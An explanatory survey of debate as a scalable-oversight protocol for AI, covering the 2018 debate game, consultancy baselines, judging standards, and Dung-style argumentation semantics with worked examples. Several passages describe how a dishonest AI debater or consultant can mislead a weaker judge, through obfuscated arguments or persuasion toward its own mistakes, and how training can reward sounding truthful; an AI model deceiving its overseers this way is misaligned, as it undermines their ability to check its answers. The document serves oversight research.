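# Debate protocols for scalable oversight: do judges' verdicts track argument acceptance?

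## What is debate between AI systems, and what does its judge decide?

Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a judge who decides between them. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, and usually could not have settled the question alone. The judge's verdict can be used to check an answer before someone relies on it, or as a reward signal for training the two systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the protocol, and most later versions modify it.

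### The oversight problem

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that score well. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true from false, the training rewards a model for sounding truthful whether or not it is.

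*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. The problem gets harder as the systems improve.

Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering tasks that are progressively harder for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. Other tasks are beyond the person's abilities, but the person can still recognize success, as when an oddly built robot lands a backflip. With harder questions, even a finished, explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A developer could train a system to point out such flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so someone has to look for flaws in the criticism too.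 In debate, two systems continue this process, objecting to each other until the point still in dispute is small enough for a person to judge.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes between using an oversight protocol to catch a model's false statement when the model is in use and using it to make honesty the best policy for a model in training. Errors do more harm in training, because rewarding a bad answer teaches the model to produce more like it, whereas a failed check lets one bad answer through.

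### The game of 2018

The original game has five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which system wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

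Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge with wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The systems learn by playing many such games against copies of themselves, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. Once the systems are trained, a user can skip the debate by stopping after the second step and taking the answer.

In the running example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge hadn't considered, and Alaska is ahead again. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should continue until one system no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge shouldn't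 stop earlier just because they feel sure, since they might have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport, and then sure of Alaska before learning about the expedited service.

By design, the debate follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, so it leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. A novice at Go cannot evaluate a professional's opening move, which depends on every possible continuation, but can watch two professionals play one game to the end and count the score. That game is evidence about the opening only because both players were strong. Likewise, one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree only if each debater picked the best objection it had.

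The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a system that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues then hope that both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. They also show that an idealised version with perfect debaters could answer questions far harder than its judge could check alone. They regard the claim's truth in a given setting as an empirical question, and they list reasons for doubt. One is that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a false opening that fits the judge's beliefs may persuade the judge despite any rebuttal. Another is that many sound judgements weigh several lines of evidence together, which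 a debate that follows a single line may handle badly. In its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses and concedes that humans "might simply be poor judges".

### What later designs change

In the original game, each system picks its own answer, so none has to lie. Experimenters mostly assign the sides instead, because testing whether a judge can spot a falsehood requires one debater to defend one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one about little-known technologies, for example on whether American policy in the 1970s restrained an existing supersonic airliner market or merely funded exploratory research. They also required each debater to keep to one coherent line, because models tuned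 to be truthful might otherwise drift into defending the same position in different words. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied a format between these two, called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Open debate is closer to how a developer would use debate in training.

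Turn order determines which statements the debaters can answer. If they speak in sequence, the second can respond to the first's latest point and also gets the last word. If they write simultaneously, each sees only the earlier rounds, and both closing statements go unanswered. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous turns to remove any advantage of position, though the game may then be noisier and harder to learn. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were people, used simultaneous openings and alternating turns afterwards. They also held back each pair of speeches until both were finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest.

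In 2018 no AI debater could out-argue people, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software verified as verbatim. These quotations amounted to at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from detective stories with known culprits. One model accuses the culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect, in six turns: two accounts of the scene, two accusations and two rebuttals. The debaters may reinterpret evidence in their rebuttals but may not introduce any, so a fact that neither side has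 mentioned by the fourth turn stays out of the debate.

When evidence is hidden from the judge, a debate can help simply by revealing facts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that possibility in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by showing judges the whole programming problem or logic puzzle and the proposed solution, so the judges needed help only with checking the solution.

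Judges can also take part in the debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared a silent judge, who reads the transcript at the end, with an interactive judge, who may question either debater after each round. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues asked questions too, and at every turn they stated how probable they thought each answer was. They also chose when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. The debaters could see the judges' probabilities and adapt their next speech to them.

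The last choice is which roles the systems take. Both can advocate rival answers, or, in a proposer-critic debate, one can give an answer and the other assess or attack it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the proposer-critic format. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model whose parameters stay fixed judges the result eight times. Each debater receives its share of the votes as its reward, so if six votes favour Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge rules only on whether Alice's final answer is correct, so a correct answer with a flawed derivation should win. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may also agree with the proposer, and both can then win or lose together, unlike in the zero-sum debate of 2018. *Collaborative Disagreement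 Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a process in which two systems work through their disagreement step by step toward a consensus, which the judge then checks.

### Consultancy and direct answering

A judge who answers correctly after a debate may have known the answer before it. The simplest control is direct answering, in which the judge gets the question and no help. Khan and colleagues ran it in two forms. A naive judge sees only the question and the candidate answers, so its accuracy reflects guessing and prior knowledge, including anything a model learned because the test was in its training data. An expert judge reads the full text, which gives a reasonable upper bound on accuracy. Carro and colleagues used no separate control group and instead questioned every judge before the debate. They had about half the judges start with a false general belief,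 so they could count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled.

Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, isolates the effect of having an opponent. A single system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it, but nobody argues back. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled its length limits so that judges read as much per round as they would in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person faces one fluent and possibly dishonest source. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

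Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for debate, though, because a coin flip decides which side the consultant argues. Beating it shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time, which few people doubted. They also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whatever it believes, to find out whether a model can persuade a weaker judge to accept the model's own mistakes. This version can be too strong a baseline, because current models usually believe the right answer, so a judge who simply trusts them will score very well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case, a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the system. It would be very accurate today while providing no oversight.

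Their remedy is to measure the incentive instead of the judge's accuracy. Let p<sub>T</sub> be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the system argues for it, and p<sub>F</sub> the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the system argues for that. The agent score difference is

log p<sub>T</sub> − log p<sub>F</sub>.

If a judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29, a modest reward for honesty. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The two probabilities need not add up to one because they come from separate conversations. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the debaters defend both answers in the same conversation, and the measure reduces to a score of the judge's accuracy.

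Elasky and colleagues arrange the baselines so that each adds one element. The judge first answers directly, which shows how hard the task is for it. It then sees the proposer's answer alone, then the answer with the proposer's defence, and finally both with a critic added. Any gain at the last step comes from the critic. No system has to defend an answer it rejects, so the comparison does not depend on randomly assigned sides.

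### Three standards for a verdict

The question put to the judge varies between papers. Liu and colleagues ask who committed the crime, Carro and colleagues ask which statement is correct, and Irving and colleagues ask which system said the most useful true thing. These questions can have different answers. Suppose that in the holiday debate Alice had proposed Alaska, Bob had replied with Bali, and Alice had then switched to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and Alice had abandoned its original position, even though Hawaii may be the best holiday of the three.

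A verdict can therefore be right by one standard and wrong by another. The first standard is whether the judge chose the true answer. The second is whether the judge chose the side that would win under best play, with each debater making the strongest moves that the rules, the evidence and the judge allow. The third is whether the judge chose the side whose argument is accepted given what the debaters said. An argument is accepted if it survives the objections actually raised, once the replies to them are taken into account. Formal theories of argumentation give exact rules for when an argument is accepted.

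An invented case shows how they can differ. Alice argues that the island ferry sailed on the night of 4 March, and Bob argues, correctly, that it stayed in port. Both can search the harbour archive, but the judge sees only the pages they quote and takes those as genuine. Alice quotes the harbour log, which lists a departure at nine o'clock. Bob quotes a gale warning for that evening and argues that no captain would have gone out. Alice then quotes two newspaper reports of the same ferry sailing that winter under equally severe warnings, and the debate ends. The archive also holds a shipyard receipt that places the ferry in dry dock from 2 to 9 March, but Bob never quotes it. The log was wrong because the clerk had copied it from the timetable.

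Alice's argument stands on this transcript because she answered the only objection to it. A judge who finds for Alice has read the exchange correctly but reached a false conclusion, and Alice would have lost had Bob produced the receipt. Another judge, who grew up by the sea and feels certain that ferries stay in during gales, might find for Bob. That verdict is true and matches best play, but it ignores Alice's reply to the point about gales. An accuracy score would mark only the second judge correct.

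A false answer can also win when both debaters play as well as possible. If the shipyard had burned its papers, the ferry would still have been in dry dock, but Bob could not have shown it, and Alice would win however well he played. Bob would lose too if the judge refused to believe shipyard receipts, or if the receipt were somewhere among a million unsorted pages. The last case resembles what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort. Buhl and colleagues' safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, separates the claim that training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium from the claim that debaters close to equilibrium seldom err. For the second claim, they assume both that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough and that the protocol defeats obfuscated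 arguments.

Even experienced debaters often make Bob's mistake. Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from a university debating team, yet in 46% of the cases where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that was available. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the final choice. Both kinds of mistake count against the judge's accuracy, but neither figure measures how often the judge misread the arguments that the debaters did make.

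## When does formal argumentation theory count an argument as accepted?

Deciding whether a judge misread a debate requires a rule that determines which of the debaters' arguments are accepted. The standard rules come from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*.

Dung starts from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and tries to make it exact. In the opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the second speaker's government for refusing to recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so the same reasoning blames both governments and neither speaker has won yet. The first speaker then says that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would excuse the refusal to recognise it. If the exchange ends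 there, the first speaker has won.

Whether an argument has the last word in this sense depends little on when it is made. The charge of terrorism is accepted because nobody answers it, and it would also have been accepted if the accuser had opened with it.

### Arguments, attacks and defence

An argumentation framework, or argument graph, consists of a set of arguments, drawn as dots, and a list of which argument attacks which, drawn as arrows. Dung leaves out everything else about an argument, including its premises, its wording and who made it.

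*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) turns such graphs into small puzzles about witnesses. The reader should believe a witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. In one puzzle, witness A says that the train is late, B and C each say that A is lying, and D says that C is lying. Each witness's testimony counts as one argument, so the graph has four arguments and three attacks: B and C each attack A, and D attacks C.

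Dung's idea is that reasonable people should be able to defend everything they accept by means of other things they accept. Three definitions express this:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

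In the puzzle, the set {A, D} is conflict-free but not admissible. D attacks C, but neither A nor D attacks B, so the set does not defend A against B. The set {B, D} is admissible because no argument attacks B or D. The empty set is admissible in every graph because it has no members to defend.

Now write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Dung calls F the characteristic function of the graph. Each of the four semantics in the 1995 paper selects certain sets of arguments, which Dung calls extensions:

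- A complete extension is a conflict-free set S for which F(S) = S. It contains everything it defends and nothing else.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every graph has exactly one.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that does not fit inside any larger admissible set. Every graph has at least one, and some have several.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some graphs have none.

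Every stable extension is also preferred, and every preferred extension is also complete. The four semantics differ mainly in how much they accept when the arguments allow more than one reasonable position.

### Computing the grounded extension

One can find the grounded extension of a finite graph by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing. In the witness puzzle, this takes two steps. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) use this procedure to select evidence for a language model.

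1. F(∅) = {B, D}. An argument without attackers needs no defence, so even the empty set defends it. B and D have no attackers.
2. F({B, D}) = {B, D}. The set still defends B and D. It does not defend C, because nobody attacks C's attacker, D. It does not defend A either: D takes care of C, but nobody attacks B.

The second step added nothing, so the grounded extension is {B, D}. D's testimony defeats one of A's two accusers, but B's accusation stands, and that is enough to reject A.

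Now suppose a fifth witness, E, comes forward and says that B is lying.

1. F(∅) = {D, E}. B now has an attacker, so only D and E are free of attack.
2. F({D, E}) = {A, D, E}. E attacks B and D attacks C, so the set answers both of A's accusers.
3. F({A, D, E}) = {A, D, E}.

A has gone from rejected to accepted, although E contains no claim about the train or A. This is called reinstatement, where an attacked argument becomes accepted because its attacker is defeated. *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) gives an everyday example. Ralph goes fishing on Sundays. This Sunday is Mother's Day, when he normally visits his parents, so it seems he won't go fishing. But this is a leap year, and his parents go on holiday in the spring of leap years, so the original reason for expecting Ralph to fish applies again.

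Caminada describes the same calculation with labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", and "out" if at least one attacker is "in". The labelling starts with the arguments that have no attackers, works outwards, and marks whatever remains "undecided". The labels make it easier to see the two ways an argument can fail to be accepted. It can be out because an accepted argument attacks it, as with A in the first version of the puzzle, or it can be undecided because it has an attacker that is itself undecided. Caminada also gives argument games between a proponent and an opponent that reach the same result as the labelling.

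In a single chain, where each witness accuses the one before, the opening claim stands if the number of witnesses, including the first, is odd, and falls if it is even. Where several separate chains lead to the claim, as in the puzzle, Steging and colleagues point out that every chain must contain an even number of witnesses, excluding the one who makes the claim. A single unanswered accusation is therefore enough to reject the claim, however many others are answered. They generated all 508 graphs of this shape with up to fifteen arguments, and the opening claim stands in fewer than 9% of them.

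In the witness graphs so far, all four semantics give the same result. The set {A, D, E} is the grounded extension and the only complete, preferred and stable extension. Dung proved that the semantics agree whenever a graph contains no infinite sequence of arguments each attacking the one before. For finite graphs, as *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) notes, it is enough that the arrows never form a cycle.

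Some debates between AI systems meet this condition. If every statement attacks only earlier statements, no path of arrows can return to its starting point. A proposer-critic debate has this form when the critic objects to a solution, the proposer answers the objection, and so on. A debate between rival answers, such as Alaska and Bali, often does not, because the case for each answer is also a case against the other.

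### When arguments attack each other

In another version of the station example, B, D and E are absent, and C still says that A is lying. Two new witnesses, G and H, call each other liars, and both also call C a liar.

If we leave A out for now, each of the remaining arguments, G, H and C, has at least one attacker, so F(∅) = ∅. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and all three arguments are undecided under grounded semantics. G and H attack each other, so each defends itself against the other, and there are two preferred extensions, {G} and {H}. Since G and H both attack C, C is out under preferred semantics whichever extension one chooses, rather than undecided.

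Adding A makes the preferred and grounded semantics differ on what to accept. Only C attacks A. The preferred extensions are now {A, G} and {A, H}, so A belongs to both, but the grounded extension is still empty. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin call this pattern "floating" acceptance in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*.

The argument for preferred semantics is that C is a liar whether G or H is honest, so A should be accepted. This assumes that one of the two is honest, but G and H might both be unreliable, in which case nobody has discredited C. Grounded semantics doesn't make this assumption, but it leaves A in doubt. Caminada discusses a compromise, ideal semantics, which selects the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. Here the preferred extensions have only A in common, and A alone is not admissible because it cannot be defended against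 C without G or H, so the ideal extension is also empty.

When there are several extensions, an argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, A is sceptically accepted, G and H are only credulously accepted, and C is neither. Under grounded semantics there is only one extension, so the two kinds of acceptance coincide.

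Credulous acceptance can be such a weak test that every competing option passes it. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) models a doctor who can start treatment X or Y at once, or wait for more data. The graph has three stable extensions, one for each choice, so all three choices are credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted. The extensions for X and Y share no arguments.

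A judge who must name a winner faces the same difficulty. If two debaters have only offered rival answers that attack each other, credulous acceptance permits a verdict for either, and grounded semantics supports neither. The judge needs another argument, or a reason to think one answer is stronger, before a verdict can follow from the arguments.

Grounded semantics can seem too cautious even where there is only one sensible position. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) works through a graph in which two arguments attack each other and one of them also attacks itself. This would happen if one witness said that nobody at the station, which includes that witness, can be believed, and another replied that this is nonsense. The reply belongs to the only preferred extension, because its one attacker can never be part of an admissible set,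 but it is not in the grounded extension, because no other argument defends it.

Cycles of three produce a different result. In Caminada's example, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is unreliable, and Elmo says that Bert is unreliable. Suppose one accepts Bert's statement. Then Ernie's falls, so Elmo's stands, and Elmo's statement defeats Bert's. The same contradiction follows from starting with either of the others. The only complete extension is therefore empty, and there is no stable extension at all. (CF2 and some other later semantics give up admissibility and treat such cycles differently.)

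Dung thought a well-built graph could lack a stable extension. For example, if three people each love the next in a circle, no arrangement of marriages among them is stable, and a correct model should show this. Dung took this as a reason to prefer a semantics that always gives an answer, even when the answer for some arguments is that nobody can defend them.

### Acceptance by degree

All of these semantics sort arguments into a few classes, whereas a gradual semantics gives each argument a number, usually between 0 and 1. One of the best known is QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) use it as a standard against which to compare language models' rankings.

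QuAD needs two things that Dung's framework does not have. Arguments can support one another as well as attack, and every argument x starts with a base strength θ(x), which is how convincing it would be if nobody had said anything for or against it. Its final strength σ(x) depends on the final strengths of its attackers and supporters:

- With neither attackers nor supporters, σ(x) = θ(x).
- With attackers only, σ(x) = θ(x) × ∏(1 − σ(b)), where the product runs over all attackers b.
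- With supporters only, σ(x) = 1 − (1 − θ(x)) × ∏(1 − σ(c)), where the product runs over all supporters c.
- With both, σ(x) is the average of the attackers-only value and the supporters-only value.

One works from the arguments that have neither attackers nor supporters towards the main claim, so the graph must not contain cycles.

A claim with base strength 0.5 has a final strength of 0.5 if nothing attacks it. If one argument of strength 0.5 attacks it, its strength drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If a third argument, also of strength 0.5, then attacks the attacker, the attacker drops to 0.25 and the claim rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, recovering half of what it lost.

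Other gradual semantics use different formulas but can show the same pattern. Han and colleagues give one called quadratic energy, in which a claim with attackers of total strength z and no supporters loses the fraction z²/(1 + z²) of its base strength.

| Situation, with all base strengths 0.5 | Grounded semantics | QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks the claim | accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
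| One argument attacks the claim | rejected | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Another argument attacks the attacker | accepted | 0.375 | about 0.431 |

In QuAD, a claim with a base strength above zero recovers fully only if its attacker's strength falls to zero. This requires a rebuttal of strength 1, unless the attacker's strength was zero to begin with. Whether this is a defect depends on what strength represents. If it represents how far a reader should trust an argument, then a half-convincing rebuttal should leave some doubt. Grounded semantics can't represent that doubt because it treats a rebuttal as either succeeding or failing.

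The two approaches can rank claims in opposite orders. In the witness puzzle with every base strength at 0.5, A scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 before E speaks. Afterwards A scores 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.28, slightly above its accusers B and C, which both score 0.25. Adding a third accuser, whom another witness accuses, would lower A's score to about 0.21. A claim with a single accuser whom nobody contradicts scores 0.25. QuAD therefore ranks a claim with three answered objections below one with a single unanswered objection, while grounded semantics accepts the first and rejects the second.

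QuAD and grounded semantics also differ on long chains, where each argument attacks the one before it. If every argument has base strength 0.5, the opening claim's QuAD score goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.34375 as the chain grows, and approaches one third. Under grounded semantics, the claim alternates between accepted and rejected with each added argument. A judge who weighed arguments the way QuAD does would hardly notice the tenth reply, though it reverses the outcome under grounded semantics.

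Support matters most in debates that accumulate evidence, such as one that Sanayei and colleagues take from the website DebatePedia. Its main claim is that random sobriety tests deter drunk driving. One argument attacks this claim on the grounds that many countries have had random tests for some time and have seen no real fall in drink-driving figures. Another argument, that there is little evidence of deterrence, supports this attack and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.75. Three arguments support the main claim, but counterarguments attack two of them, so the three have strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

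The attack alone would reduce the claim to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The support alone would raise it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.859. The average of the two is about 0.492, so after eight arguments the claim is very close to its starting score of 0.5. Without the support arrows, the claim would be rejected under Dung's semantics, because nobody in the debate attacks the argument about other countries' figures.

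Averaging lets a supporter of strength zero raise a claim's score. A claim of base strength 0.5 with one attacker of strength 0.5 scores 0.25. Adding a supporter of strength zero introduces a supporters-only value of 0.5, so the average rises to 0.375, as much as a decent rebuttal would have raised it. A revised version, DF-QuAD, avoids this. The formula that Han and colleagues give subtracts the effect of the supporters from the effect of the attackers before adjusting the base strength, so a supporter of strength zero changes nothing.

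### What the theory takes as given

Baroni and colleagues divide the use of an argumentation theory into three steps: identifying the arguments and the attacks between them, applying a semantics to find the accepted arguments, and working out which conclusions those arguments support. Dung's semantics belong entirely to the second step and depend only on the structure of the attack graph, not on the content of the arguments.

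Most of the difficulty in reading a real debate lies in the first step, drawing the graph of which arguments attack which. In the earlier ferry debate, if Bob's gale warning attacks Alice's harbour log and Alice's newspaper reports attack the gale warning, the grounded extension contains the log and the reports, and Alice's argument is accepted. But a judge might think that two reports of earlier crossings show only that the captain sometimes took risks, and don't weaken the warning for this particular night. That judge would draw no arrow from the reports to the warning, and the same semantics would then reject Alice's argument.

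In some theories, whether an attack succeeds depends on the relative strength of the two arguments. In the versions Modgil reviews in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, an attack fails if the target is strictly preferable to the attacker, for instance because the target comes from a more reliable source. The preferences have to be supplied separately. Han and colleagues get theirs from a model that scores the credibility of each piece of evidence. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and if their scores are equal, neither attacks the other. Two contradictory pieces with equal scores therefore both enter the grounded extension if nothing else attacks them. The set is conflict-free in Dung's sense even though the two pieces cannot both be true.

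Gradual semantics also need base strengths to be supplied from outside. Sanayei and colleagues used debates that had none, so they gave every argument a base strength of 0.5. They describe this as a neutral starting point and acknowledge that in practice arguments differ in initial strength. A judge who gave the sobriety-test debate different scores might have started from different base strengths and then combined them exactly as QuAD prescribes.

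### Acceptance and truth

Even with the right graph, acceptance depends on which arguments someone has put forward. *On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics* (2018) describes a framework as a snapshot of a discussion. According to Modgil, what counts in a dialogue is whether an argument is justified given the participants' public statements, whatever else they privately believe. If Bob knows of a decisive objection and keeps it to himself, the graph does not include it.

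This makes acceptance non-monotonic: new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. In ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If Bob had quoted the shipyard receipt and Alice had no answer to it, the receipt would have replaced the log in the grounded extension and the newspaper reports would have remained, although the facts about the ferry would have been the same.

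Rejecting an argument does not make its conclusion false either. If B's accusation stands, A's testimony should not be believed under the puzzle's rule, but A could still be right about the train by accident, and the departure board might provide a separate argument that the train is late. Rejecting the conclusion itself requires checking every argument in the graph that supports it, which is the third step that Baroni and colleagues distinguish.

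Caminada distinguishes two senses in which a statement can be justified. In the model-theoretic sense, it is true in every possible situation that fits the premises. In the dialectical sense, someone can defend it in a rational discussion. Dung's semantics concern the dialectical sense. Dung concedes that nobody can prove formally that the semantics capture this sense correctly, and instead supports them by showing that they reproduce the results of several established systems of reasoning and of solutions in game theory.

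An accepted argument can therefore have a false conclusion without any mistake in the semantics or in the graph. To infer that the conclusion is probably true, one must also assume that the base strengths or preferences are roughly right, that the evidence the debaters cite is genuine, and that somebody would have raised a decisive objection if one existed.

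## When do winning a debate and having an accepted argument coincide?

If both debaters play as well as they can, one of them will raise a decisive objection whenever one exists, so the winner might also be the side whose argument is accepted. In argumentation theory, winning under best play does coincide with acceptance if the game has the right rules. Debates between AI systems resemble that game, but they stop after a fixed number of turns, follow a single line of argument and depend on a judge.

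### The game for grounded acceptance

A two-player game can test whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension without computing the extension. Modgil and Caminada describe the usual version in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. A proponent states the argument being tested. The opponent and proponent then take turns, each attacking the argument just given. A player with no legal reply loses. Only the opponent may repeat an argument.

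A dispute is a sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before it. A dispute tree shows all the possible disputes, with the argument under test at the root and each argument's attackers below it. In the station puzzle, A says that the train is late, B and C each call A a liar, D calls C a liar, and E calls B a liar. The tree has two branches, A–B–E and A–C–D, and the proponent has the last move in both.

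Without E, the opponent can win by playing B, because the proponent has no reply. But if the opponent plays C instead, the proponent answers with D and wins the dispute, although A is not in the grounded extension. A single victory may show only that the opponent chose badly. The test is therefore whether the proponent has a winning strategy, which is a plan with one reply to every argument the opponent might choose, so that every dispute ends with the proponent's move. Modgil and Caminada give the theorem that, in a finite graph, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension.

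The proponent must also choose well. In an example that Jha and colleagues work through, retold here with witnesses, c makes a claim and d calls c a liar. Both e and f call d a liar, and they also call each other liars. Finally, g calls f a liar, and nobody contradicts g. The proponent of c has to answer d:

- Answering with f loses, because the opponent replies with g.
- Answering with e leaves the opponent only one reply, f. If the proponent then tries e again, the dispute goes round in a circle.
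- Answering with e, and then answering f with g, wins.

Only the last of these is a winning strategy for grounded acceptance. An accepted argument can therefore lose a debate because its defender chose the wrong argument to support it.

The rule about repetition determines which semantics the game tests. Suppose G and H attack each other and there are no other arguments. The proponent states G, the opponent replies with H, and the proponent's only possible answer is to repeat G, which the rule forbids. G therefore fails the test, which is the correct result because the grounded extension is empty. Modgil and Caminada describe another game in which the opponent may not repeat an argument but the proponent may, as long as the proponent's arguments don't conflict. In that game the proponent can answer H by repeating G, and the opponent has no moves left. G passes because this game tests whether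 an argument belongs to some preferred extension, and G belongs to one.

### Solving the game backwards

The link between winning and acceptance is simplest in a finite graph without cycles. Every argument in such a graph is either in or out. An undecided argument must have an undecided attacker, which must have an undecided attacker of its own, and so on without end, and a finite graph without cycles has no endless sequence of attackers. Once "undecided" is impossible, the two labelling rules reduce to one:

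*An argument is accepted if and only if none of its attackers is accepted.*

Game theorists solve finite games with the same rule, which they call backward induction. They work out who has won in each final position, then move back one turn at a time. If whoever cannot reply loses, a debater who has just played an argument wins under best play if and only if the other side has no winning reply. In the station puzzle, D and E win for whoever plays them because nobody can answer them. B and C lose because each can be met with a winning reply, so A wins.

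Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, write the two rules as one-line logic programs:

- defeated(X) ← attacks(Y, X), not defeated(Y)
- win(X) ← move(X, Y), not win(Y)

The first rule is that an argument is defeated if an undefeated argument attacks it. The second is that a position is won for the player about to move if that player can move to a position that is not won for the opponent. The rules are the same apart from the names and the direction of the arrows, and Ludäscher and Xia call them "identical twins". A won position corresponds to a defeated argument, and a lost position to an accepted one, because "win" refers to the player who has to reply.

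The correspondence also holds when there are cycles. In a cycle, sometimes neither player can force a win, but both can keep moving forever. These positions are draws and correspond to undecided arguments. The game for grounded acceptance forbids the proponent to repeat an argument, which turns these draws into losses for the proponent and so puts the burden of proof on that player.

In *Winning by Numbers*, Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher extend the correspondence between winning and acceptance to the length of the game. They use a measure called remoteness, the number of moves left if the winner finishes as quickly as possible and the loser delays as long as possible. D and E have remoteness 0, B and C have 1, and A has 2. Remoteness is always even for accepted arguments, odd for rejected ones and infinite for undecided ones. Defending A therefore takes two more statements, one from each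 side.

### Why a short debate can settle a very hard question

Irving and colleagues also rely on best play in their main theorem, but in their game the judge decides at the end who has won. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H, which takes the question and the debate as input and returns a verdict. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

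Without debate, H can answer only the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer, a class called P. If Alice may make one statement, H can also answer questions in NP, those for which a correct "yes" has a proof that is easy to check. For example, it may be very hard to tell whether a salesman can visit a hundred cities within a given distance, but if Alice supplies a route, H only has to add up the distances.

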